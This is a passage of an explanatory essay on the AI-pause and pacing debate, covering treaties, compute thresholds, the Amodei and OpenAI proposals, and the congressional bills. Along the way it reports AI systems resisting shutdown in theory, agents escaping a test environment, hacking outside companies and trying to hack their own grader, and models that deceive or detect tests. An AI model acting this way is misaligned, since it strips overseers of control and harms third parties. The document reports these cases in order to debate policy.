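The third step explains why pause advocates don't want AI developers to rely on trial and error as other industries do. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nearly any goal gives a capable system reasons to stay switched on, gather resources and keep people from interfering. A system with the goal of designing better batteries, for example, can't do so if somebody shuts it down. It would also have a reason to behave well until people could no longer stop it. Developers would therefore learn whether their alignment methods worked on a superintelligence only when it was too late to fix them.

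LeCun has called the idea of AI as an existential threat "complete B.S.". He argues that a desire to dominate doesn't come with intelligence, and that people have it because they evolved as social animals with hierarchies. This is a good answer to anyone who imagines an ambitious or vengeful machine, but a weaker one to the battery example, where the machine resists being switched off because that would stop it from doing its work.

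Narayanan and Kapoor object more convincingly that intelligence is different from power. A brilliant system with no money, legal authority or control over machinery can't do much, and they expect people to hand these over only after a long record of reliable work on less important tasks. They also doubt that AI will be vastly better than people with good tools at some of the skills a takeover would require, such as persuasion and political forecasting.

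AI systems may get access that nobody gave them. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that an OpenAI system hacked into another AI company on its own in July. People recovered from that. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds.

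No experiment can show what a superintelligence would do if it escaped human control, so this step relies on reasoning much more than the first two do. People who find that reasoning too speculative will probably side with Narayanan and Kapoor, who favour preparing for many kinds of accident over a drastic policy aimed at one.

### Why companies don't stop by themselves

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and to use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts would audit. It urged governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. The letter stated that other AI work could continue.

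More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no leading company announced a pause and no government imposed one. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later. The letter did help bring the subject into politics. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

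The heads of the companies often agree about the danger. Dario Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at one in four, Swenson reports, and some chief executives now back slowing down so that safety measures can catch up. They keep building anyway, which can look sensible from inside any one company. If one company stops and its rivals don't, the world is hardly any safer, and that company loses customers, its best researchers and its influence over the outcome.

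Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about races, because businesses have strong reasons to avoid unreliable products, and regulators can deal with the industries where those reasons fail. That probably holds for most harms. A carmaker whose self-driving cars kept crashing would soon lose its buyers. Extinction is different, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. A firm worth $1 trillion that takes a 1% risk of killing everyone has an expected loss of $10 billion, and it may expect to earn far more than that by beating its competitors.

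### What the campaigns ask for

Later campaigns have asked for more than the 2023 letter did. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the Trump ally Steve Bannon and several well-known artists.

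The Statement doesn't ask anyone to stop training frontier models now. A company could sign it and release a much stronger model the next day, as long as the model wasn't a superintelligence. But someone would have to know in advance which training run would produce a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop AI development well before it becomes too dangerous, because nobody knows where that point is. They call for a worldwide treaty that would require international monitoring of anyone with more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024. They would also ban publishing research that makes AI training more efficient. If a country refused to join and built a forbidden data centre, they think other countries should be willing to destroy the data centre, even at the risk of war. The draft treaty from their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts much of this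 into legal language but sets the limit at sixteen chips.

PauseAI, which the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, holds legal protests and lobbies politicians. It set its proposed limit at GPT-4's level, which the leading models have since far surpassed. Stop AI, a smaller group in San Francisco, wants a permanent ban on superintelligence and uses non-violent civil disobedience. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested some of them.

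In the newest attempt to stop frontier AI, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They ask a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint lists five practices as unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence.

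No statute bans these things by name, so the plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop business practices that break other laws. They allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems. They also say they have had to divert resources from other work. This matters because private plaintiffs can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property, and in 2023 the state's Supreme Court accepted that an organisation's diverted staff time can count.

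The headline of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks but not extinction. That seems wise, since a judge can examine a cyberattack that has already happened. Persuading a state court to freeze a whole industry will still be very hard. No court had ruled on the lawsuit's claims by mid-November.

| | What would stop | Who would enforce it | When it would end |
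|---|---|---|---|
| **Open letter (2023)** | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | The companies, or governments if they refused | After at least six months |
| **Statement on Superintelligence (2025)** | Developing superintelligence | Not specified | After scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| **Yudkowsky and Soares (2025)** | Work leading towards superintelligence, worldwide | States, by treaty and if necessary by force | No date |
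| **PauseAI** | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | An international agency under a treaty | When developers can build them safely and under democratic control |
| **Stop AI** | Developing superintelligence | Governments | Never |
| **Public Citizen and others (2026)** | New models from five American companies | A Californian court | When a court lifts the order |

Lifland and colleagues want the companies to start with an industry-wide pause, or at least a substantial slowdown, and governments to follow with an international agreement. This order makes sense if they are right about 2027, because few arms-control treaties have gone from first talks to inspections in a year.

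### What an enforceable halt would need

A treaty needs a threshold that inspectors can measure. Computing power is the usual choice, because nobody can measure how capable a model will be before training it. The draft treaty's limit of sixteen unmonitored chips helps enforce its ceiling of 10²⁴ operations. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice a training run gets perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, sixteen unmonitored H100s would take about five years to reach the ceiling, while a thousand would take about a month.

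The threshold also has to fall over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving roughly every eight months. If that continued for four years, a training run at an unchanged threshold would achieve what takes 64 times as much computing power today. The stricter plans therefore restrict research as well as training, but research is much harder to police because a good idea can be written on a single page. Given METR's findings, existing models could also continue some of that research during a halt.

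Then inspectors have to find the chips. New ones are fairly easy to count, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. But millions of chips are already in use, and smugglers are good at moving them. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Satellites can spot the largest data centres, but they would probably miss a thousand chips in an old factory, which would use about as much electricity as a thousand American homes.

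Chips that run existing models can also train new ones, so counting them isn't enough. Inspectors need to know what a data centre is doing, but its owners will not want to reveal trade or military secrets. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way around this. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were working on, and the owner would keep a record of the training. Inspectors could then rerun small, randomly chosen parts of the training and check that the results matched. A large hidden run would leave a gap in the record. Rival states have never tried this, and each would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the chips.

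States have managed something comparable before. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Missiles are simpler to inspect than software, but the treaty shows that bitter rivals will sometimes accept intrusive checks.

Finally, a halt needs a condition for ending it. A six-month limit is clear, but it would expire whether or not the problem had been solved. Requiring "broad scientific consensus" would tie the end of the halt to a solution, but LeCun and Yudkowsky will probably never agree, so somebody would have to decide how much dissent is acceptable. Research on test awareness makes this harder, because passing a test is poor grounds for lifting a ban if the model can tell it is being tested. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that future researchers whose intelligence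 has been enhanced by biotechnology might solve alignment, which could take decades.

### Would China carry on?

The most common objection is that China wouldn't stop if America did. President Trump supports rapid development largely to stay ahead of China. The objection is serious for the Public Citizen lawsuit, because a judge in San Francisco can restrain Google but not DeepSeek. Most pause advocates, however, want a halt that binds China too, so their problem is whether China would agree to a treaty and keep to it.

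Whether China would honor a treaty to pause frontier AI depends a great deal on what its leaders believe about alignment. If a superintelligence would kill everyone, including its builders, then winning the race is worth nothing, and China has as much reason to stop as America does. If the winner could control the superintelligence, it might gain permanent military supremacy, and both countries would be tempted to cheat. An American who thinks alignment is easy therefore has much more reason to distrust a treaty than one who thinks it is nearly impossible.

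The Bletchley declaration is one hopeful sign. Another is the agreement between Xi Jinping and Joe Biden in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither promise required China to give anything up, so they are weak evidence of what it would concede. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a less hopeful precedent. It had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme.

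Racing might not keep America ahead either. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the method and perhaps the weights. America's lead would last only until the theft, and both countries would have a system that nobody knew how to align. Better security would help, but that also takes time.

### Would a halt cause a sudden jump later?

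Another objection is that computing power would pile up while nobody was allowed to use it for training. When the halt ended, developers could train vastly larger models, and society would face within a few months changes it might otherwise have had years to absorb. People call this a "compute overhang". OpenAI's Sam Altman used the idea in 2023 to argue that an earlier start might bring a slower and safer transition. A year later the Wall Street Journal reported that he was trying to raise trillions of dollars for chip factories, which would have greatly increased the supply of computing power.

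The jump in computing power between the last training run before a pause and the first one after it would depend on investment during the pause. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown roughly fourfold each year. If companies kept buying chips at that pace through a three-year halt, the next run could be 64 times as large as the last. But much of that growth comes from higher spending, and investors would have less reason to keep increasing it if nobody could train a new model. If spending stayed level and the cost of computing halved every two years, the next run could be only about three times as large. The actual increase would probably fall between these two figures, since companies would still want chips to run their existing models.

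Governments could reduce the jump by limiting chip production, or by raising the ceiling in small steps when the halt ends. Both measures require governments to still be in control at that point, when companies and generals would be most impatient. The overhang is therefore a strong objection to a halt that expires with nothing to replace it, like the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter, but a fairly weak objection to a treaty that also governs what follows.

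### Who would hold the power?

An agency that could stop anyone in the world from training a large model would need to know who owned powerful chips and how they were using them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting control of AI to a few actors, which they call nonproliferation, invites abuse of power and leaves everyone exposed if those few fail. They would rather build resilience, for example by helping many organisations use AI to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers exploit them.

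The surveillance would be narrower than it sounds. Hardly any private person owns sixteen H100s, so inspectors would visit companies, universities and government laboratories and have no reason to look at anyone's laptop. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects nuclear sites in most of the world's countries without having become a world government. One reason is that it only inspects and reports, while any punishment is up to the member states and the UN Security Council. An AI agency could work the same way. (The permanent members of the Security Council can veto punishments, so this protects them better than it protects anyone else.)

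Pause advocates point out that racing concentrates power too. If one company or state built an obedient superintelligence, its owner would have more power than any inspector. A treaty that exempted military laboratories might therefore be worse than none, because the most dangerous work would continue where the public could see it least.

A more ordinary problem is that a halt would favor companies that already have models. The draft treaty would leave safe existing models in use, so their owners could keep selling them for years while no newcomer could legally train a rival. Accelerationists who worry about regulatory capture could cite this as a clear example. Governments might regulate the prices of the old models or force their owners to license them, but that would give officials even more power over the industry.

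## Positions between stopping and full speed

People who reject both a worldwide halt and development at full speed make two kinds of proposals. Defensive acceleration, or d/acc, is about which technologies to develop first, and pacing is about how fast frontier AI should advance.

### Buterin's reply to Andreessen

Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, coined the term d/acc in November 2023. His essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) came out six weeks after Andreessen's manifesto, and Fortune (2023) described it as a response. Buterin agrees with Andreessen that technology is usually good and that delaying it does great harm, but he thinks AI is fundamentally different from other inventions and calls for unusual care with it.

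He is also wary of the safety camp. Unchained quotes him complaining that both sides have too many plans that involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power". Such plans include companies' promises to build superintelligence responsibly and proposals for a single agency to license every large training run.

Buterin's alternative builds on an older idea. In 2002, Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that reduce existential risk. The order can matter even if every invention arrives eventually. A world that has a vaccine before anyone can engineer the disease is safer than one that gets the disease first. Buterin adds a political argument:

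1. Some technologies make it easier to attack people, and others make it easier to protect them.
2. Where protection is easy, people can be safe without a powerful ruler.
3. Which technologies arrive first depends partly on what people fund.
4. So people should put money and talent into protective technologies first, especially ones that nobody has to control centrally.

The third step has good support. Governments spent billions of dollars on Covid vaccines in 2020 and had them within a year. The second step is more doubtful. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin contrasts island powers, which he thinks are more inclined towards freedom and trade, with the Mongolian steppe, where people had to conquer or be conquered. But Britain was an island too, and it built the largest empire in history, so being hard to invade may make a country freer without making it less likely to conquer others.

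Many of the technologies he favours are fairly ordinary. To protect against pandemics, he likes better air filters, ultraviolet lamps that kill airborne germs, and tests that find new viruses in sewage. He wants cryptography and software mathematically proven to work as intended as defences against hackers. He praises Community Notes as a tool against misinformation. This feature of the social network X adds a correction to a post only when users who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. *The d/acc Vision* (Buterin, 2024), a talk at an Ethereum conference, covered a similar range, including physical resilience, longevity and decentralised AI.

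In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), physicist Michael Nielsen welcomed Buterin's essay for combining ideas that people often treat as opposed. Broad appeal can be a warning sign, because it may come from easy examples such as air filters, which almost everyone likes. Technologies that help both attackers and defenders are harder cases.

### Technologies that serve both sides

In April 2026, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Such a model can help defenders fix the flaws or attackers break in.

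Who gains depends on who has the model first and how quickly they act. Suppose an attacker and a software company find the same flaw on the same day. The attacker needs a day to exploit it. The company needs a week to write a fix, and a hospital takes another two months to install it, so the hospital is exposed for about nine weeks. If defenders had the model three months before anyone else, the hospital would have the fix installed in time. But somebody would have to decide who counts as a defender, which is the kind of power Buterin wants to avoid.

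In the long run, such models may help defenders more than attackers, because a company can search its own program for flaws before releasing it. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, using its own models for much of the search. This would be much harder for a hospital running twenty-year-old software.

Some technologies are easier to classify as defensive than others. An air filter is almost purely defensive. A fast vaccine is mostly defensive, although an attacker could use one to protect his own side before releasing a virus. A model whose weights anyone can download spreads power widely, but nobody can take it back from a terrorist. Even alignment research could help a dictator, because it could give him an AI system that reliably does what he wants.

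Buterin's distinction therefore works better for lamps and filters than for general-purpose AI, which is what the camps mostly argue about. It is also more useful for defending against human attackers than against AI that escapes control. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends hardening the software the internet runs on and replacing old systems in critical infrastructure. It describes the equivalent plans for loss of control as "less developed" and mostly suggests research, such as into ways to detect and shut down a runaway system.

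Buterin is optimistic partly because newer technology has often fixed problems that older technology caused, such as smog, acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer. But people had years to respond to those problems, and they might not have that long with a superintelligence, a danger Buterin takes seriously. He hopes people will eventually keep up with AI by connecting their brains to computers, but current implants do little more than let paralysed patients move a cursor or produce speech.

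### Buterin against Verdon

Buterin debated Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, on a podcast from the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen Horowitz. The firm reposted it on 9 April 2026 as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* The notes to a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* summarise Verdon's position as pushing progress forward as quickly as possible, and Buterin's as accelerating more carefully to avoid concentrated power and loss of control.

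Verdon and Buterin discussed whether anyone can steer progress at all. Verdon has long held that civilisation is too complex for officials to predict, but Buterin's proposal doesn't require much prediction. A foundation that funds air filters instead of research on deadlier viruses steers progress a little without having to model the whole economy. Verdon could welcome that foundation as one more competitor. His argument is against governments that use force to hold a technology back, so the two men are closer on funding than on regulation.

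Verdon and Buterin both worry about concentrated power. Verdon mainly fears that governments and a few large companies will use safety as a reason to take control of AI. Buterin shares that fear, but he also worries that a company or an army could win the race and dominate everyone else without any help from regulators. This second worry seems better founded if frontier AI remains so expensive that only a few companies can build it. Verdon's company, Extropic, is trying to make AI hardware that uses much less energy, which could help spread control of AI more widely if it works.

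Because they share this worry, they agree on a good deal. About 18 minutes of the debate went to open-source software, open hardware and AI that runs on people's own devices, and about eight went to whether to slow AI down.

In a January 2025 essay, "d/acc: one year later", Buterin had already explained what he would slow down. He would first make people liable for the harm their AI systems cause. If that were not enough, he would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. The cut would apply to industrial-scale hardware, not laptops. To keep running, each chip would need weekly permission from three international bodies, which could only grant it to all the chips or none.

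The last condition is clever because it would stop the three bodies from switching off their rivals' AI while sparing their friends'. It would also make the pause indiscriminate, since a hospital's AI system would stop along with everyone else's if it ran on the same kind of chip. A supporter of e/acc could also object that an off switch for most of the world's AI would be the most valuable thing on Earth to capture.

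### The letter from AI companies' own staff

Pacing limits how fast frontier AI advances without halting it. It is meant to give defenders the time they often need to install filters and fix software.

The idea gained momentum on 28 July 2026 with an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Its first 1,134 signatories all worked at companies building frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). Dario Amodei was one of them. By the next day, the letter had more than 1,200 signatories (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

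The letter asks the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed this aim, saying that AI might "at some point in the future" speed up its own development so much that the world would need to limit the pace. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that now is the right time to prepare, because companies and governments that wait for an emergency will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods.

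The emergency looked closer than it had in the spring. In June, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code, and the company became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause. According to Axios, OpenAI revealed a week before the letter that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

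### Amodei's call and his plan

On 12 September, Amodei went further than the letter, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in the Hugging Face attack, a swarm of agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within 6–12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

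He thinks the 2023 proposal for a pause made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He compares studying alignment on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these problems directly. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

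His plan had three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with "employee-like access", as bank supervisors sometimes do. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace. Governments would help where the law makes such agreements difficult, since antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China's.

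On 30 November, Amodei turned this into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It has five principles, which Stanton (2026) describes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models. The government could block a release, or even training, if the risk was unacceptable.
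3. Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company.
4. After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
5. The law would limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), the fifth principle would bar companies from passing capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

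Anthropic has started to follow parts of the plan voluntarily. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better ways of detecting misuse. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment and security work. But its waiting period is only 14 days, shorter than the plan proposes. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to commercial pressure. Amodei says the period may get longer.

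### What a waiting period would do

A simple example shows how much the length matters. Suppose a company needs 120 days of research to get from one model to the next. It then trains a model that makes its research two or ten times as fast. During the waiting period, its researchers carry on at the old speed. The next model would take this many days:

| Speed-up from the new model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
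|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2 times** | 60 | 67 | 90 | 105 |
| **10 times** | 12 | 25 | 66 | 93 |

With a twofold speed-up, Anthropic's 14 days add only a week, while a 90-day wait adds more than six weeks. The longer wait matters most if AI becomes extremely good at research. A tenfold speed-up would otherwise produce a new generation every 12 days, leaving no time for testing, but a 90-day wait would stretch that to about three months.

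The rule would apply only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could avoid ever having to wait by training a series of models that were each slightly better than the last. To close this loophole, regulators would need to add up the small improvements. They would also have to distinguish capabilities research from safety research, even though the same discovery can serve both. Evaluators inside the company could help with this, which is a good reason to have them in place before the waiting period starts.

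Anthropic's version lets staff use the new model for safety and security work during the 14 days. This is much like Bostrom's differential development on a small scale, because the people doing that work get the model two weeks before the people trying to build a stronger one.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's plan. They argue for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would agree on a limit and have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They also revealed that OpenAI had paused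 training and evaluation of its top models in September.

A limit of this kind needs a measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested one eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training, before developers refine the model. The model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token.

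Suppose that the text contains four tokens, and that the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4. Multiplied together, these make 0.04. The "loss" is the average of the negative natural logarithms:

loss = −ln(0.04) / 4 ≈ 0.80

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, or about 2.2 here. That is roughly equivalent to choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens each time. If a better model gave the second token a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.25, the loss would fall to 0.63 and the perplexity to 1.9.

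OpenAI measures this on its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. The loss was about 0.99 at the time of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. That is equivalent to giving every correct token a probability of 37%. At a loss of about 0.76, or 47%, OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, or about 50%, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree not to pass a first limit until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current method of reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

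Perplexity has an advantage over computing power as a threshold because it automatically accounts for more efficient training methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate for one measure among several.

Loss would be difficult to use as a limit, however. A company can set the number of operations before training starts, but it can only forecast the loss, though it can do so quite well. The measurements would also have to be very precise, because the whole range that worries Pachocki is only 0.02 wide.

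### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He praised Pachocki for sharing the data and published Anthropic's own figures. But he thinks perplexity is not a sufficient basis for a limit.

The main problem is that perplexity doesn't measure anything a model learns after pre-training, when developers use reinforcement learning to reward it for good answers and successful actions. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, so a limit on perplexity would have applied almost equally to both. Yet GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's internal index of capability, and o1 scored 142.5.

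A company that reached the limit could therefore keep improving its models through more reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that this "may be a more dangerous path". He may well be right, because a model that learns from rewards can learn to get them by cheating, as the agents that tried to hack their own grader seem to have done. A limit meant to improve safety could push companies towards training that is harder to make safe.

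Kaplan also thinks companies could game the measure, and they don't currently measure the same thing. Each uses its own code, and tidy code is easier to predict than messy code. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic also splits text into many more tokens than OpenAI. Suppose two models each give a long word a probability of 25%. One treats it as a single token and gets a loss of 1.39. The other splits it into two tokens, each with a probability of 50%, and gets a loss of 0.69 per token. The second model looks far more capable, though its prediction is no better.

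Measuring the loss per character instead would fix the problem with tokens. All companies would also need to use the same test text, and an outside body would have to keep it secret so that nobody could train on it. The problem with reinforcement learning is harder and would require other tests alongside perplexity. Pachocki allows for this by proposing limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan wants evaluators inside the companies too, whereas Altman and Brockman don't name anyone outside the companies who would check the scores.

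### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic had also been circulating its own bill, which Politico published in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill then before Congress.

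| | Power to block a model | Other main features | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amodei's November plan** | Yes, including during training | Licensed testers, evaluators inside companies, a waiting period and limits on pace | States could go further in most areas |
| **FRONTIER Act** (Lori Trahan) | Yes | No binding federal safety standards | Keeps stronger ones |
| **MONITOR Act** (Adam Schiff) | Yes | Approval before an advanced model's release | Keeps stronger ones |
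| **SAFE AI Act** (discussion draft) | Yes | Evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to third parties and possible limits on pace | Keeps stronger ones |
| **Anthropic's leaked bill** | Only if a court sees an imminent catastrophic risk | Evaluators need no licence | Would override some |

The SAFE AI Act is the closest to Amodei's plan and goes further on liability. But most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. Even if it passed into law in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028, by which time the AI Futures Project expects AI to have replaced the best human researchers. Approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, would do little about a model that a company used only for its own research, a case that Amodei's plan covers.

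The plan is also noticeably stricter than Anthropic's own leaked bill. Quartz reported that in June the company had said state rules should stand unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as the company's proposals. The leaked bill would have overridden some state rules, though Anthropic said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. By the end of November, Amodei wanted federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. He may have changed his mind after the criticism, or the company may have asked for less in private because it thought a stricter bill could not pass. The text Anthropic supports in the next Congress will be better evidence of its position than the essay.

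None of these proposals will pass soon. Any bill that hasn't become law when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Steven Cohen, a professor at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy, of the University of Michigan, is more hopeful that Republicans have learned from the midterms and will cooperate.

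### Regulatory capture again

David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). But the plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so, like New York's RAISE Act, it would spare small start-ups. The waiting period would probably hurt the leaders most, since companies further behind could continue at full speed and catch up.

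Sacks would have a better case against the parts of the plan that deal with China. Amodei wants stricter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation, in which developers train a model on a rival's outputs. These measures might be good for national security, but they would also weaken the cheap Chinese models that compete with Anthropic's.

### Companies that are still racing

Pause advocates can say that the companies admit the danger but do very little about it. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Anthropic's delay is only six weeks. If he is right that a swarm of agents could soon take over the internet, building stronger agents in January looks reckless.

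Dave Karpf, who studies the writings of technology executives, is also unconvinced. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares while telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market. He thinks Amodei's warnings are a reason to stop trusting him with so much power.

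Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because one company's defection would be enough to endanger the public. He says that six weeks is a lot when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

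The companies' conflict of interest is a good reason to give the decisions to somebody else, as Amodei's plan would. It is a weaker reason to reject pacing itself, because a government could impose pacing whether or not the companies had suggested it.

### A "Cold War playbook"

China's foreign ministry dismissed the September calls as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Amodei's essay had warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, and his plan would slow American companies while making it harder for Chinese ones to get chips. Chinese officials could reasonably see the plan as a way for the United States to slow down without losing its lead.

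Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If they slowed down enough to gain the extra year or two he wants, and China didn't, they would lose that lead. His plan therefore depends on either an agreement with China or controls that slow China down, and the controls make an agreement harder to reach. The two countries made a modest start in September, when they took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

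President Trump opposes slowing down for a related reason. He told reporters in September, "Whoever wins AI, wins". The security consultant John Strand, quoted by TechRadar, thinks that restrictions by one company or one country will be hard to maintain until both governments and the main developers negotiate together. The Chinese charge may describe American strategy fairly, but it doesn't affect whether a swarm of misaligned agents would be dangerous, including to China, whose computers would be on the same internet.

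### An accelerationist case for pacing

The writer Venkatesh Rao thinks accelerationists should welcome pacing frontier AI development. The tagline of *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026), "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapts a military saying that soldiers who move carefully finish sooner because they make fewer mistakes.

Nuclear power is probably the best historical support for this idea. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 killed nobody, but the stricter rules and public hostility that followed contributed to the industry's long slump in the United States. A serious AI disaster could set AI back in the same way. An accelerationist who expects such a disaster might accept a 90-day wait to avoid a twenty-year freeze.

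This only works if pacing prevents disasters, and a weak version could slow companies down without making them much safer. It will also have little appeal for accelerationists who think governments rarely give up a power once they have it, since they would see the 90-day wait as the beginning of the freeze.

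## What creators want: consent, credit and payment

A company that waited 90 days before building its next model could still train that model on novels it had no permission to use.

Creators' campaigns tend to use the word "theft" for several different complaints. Erin Madeley, a union leader behind Australia's "Stop AI Theft" campaign, spoke of "theft of people's voices, their faces, their music, their stories and art" and warned of mass job losses, according to Global Voices' *Australian creatives push back against AI theft* (2026). The campaign's hashtag was #PayUp, but payment doesn't resolve every complaint. An actor who doesn't want a computer-generated copy of herself in a film may not change her mind for any fee, and an illustrator who has lost her clients needs more than a fee for her old pictures.

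### Five complaints and their remedies

| Complaint | What would satisfy it | Is payment enough? |
|---|---|---|
| **No consent** | Asking first, and accepting a refusal | No |
| **No payment** | A licence fee or a share of revenue | Yes |
| **No credit** | Naming sources, or publishing a list of training data | No |
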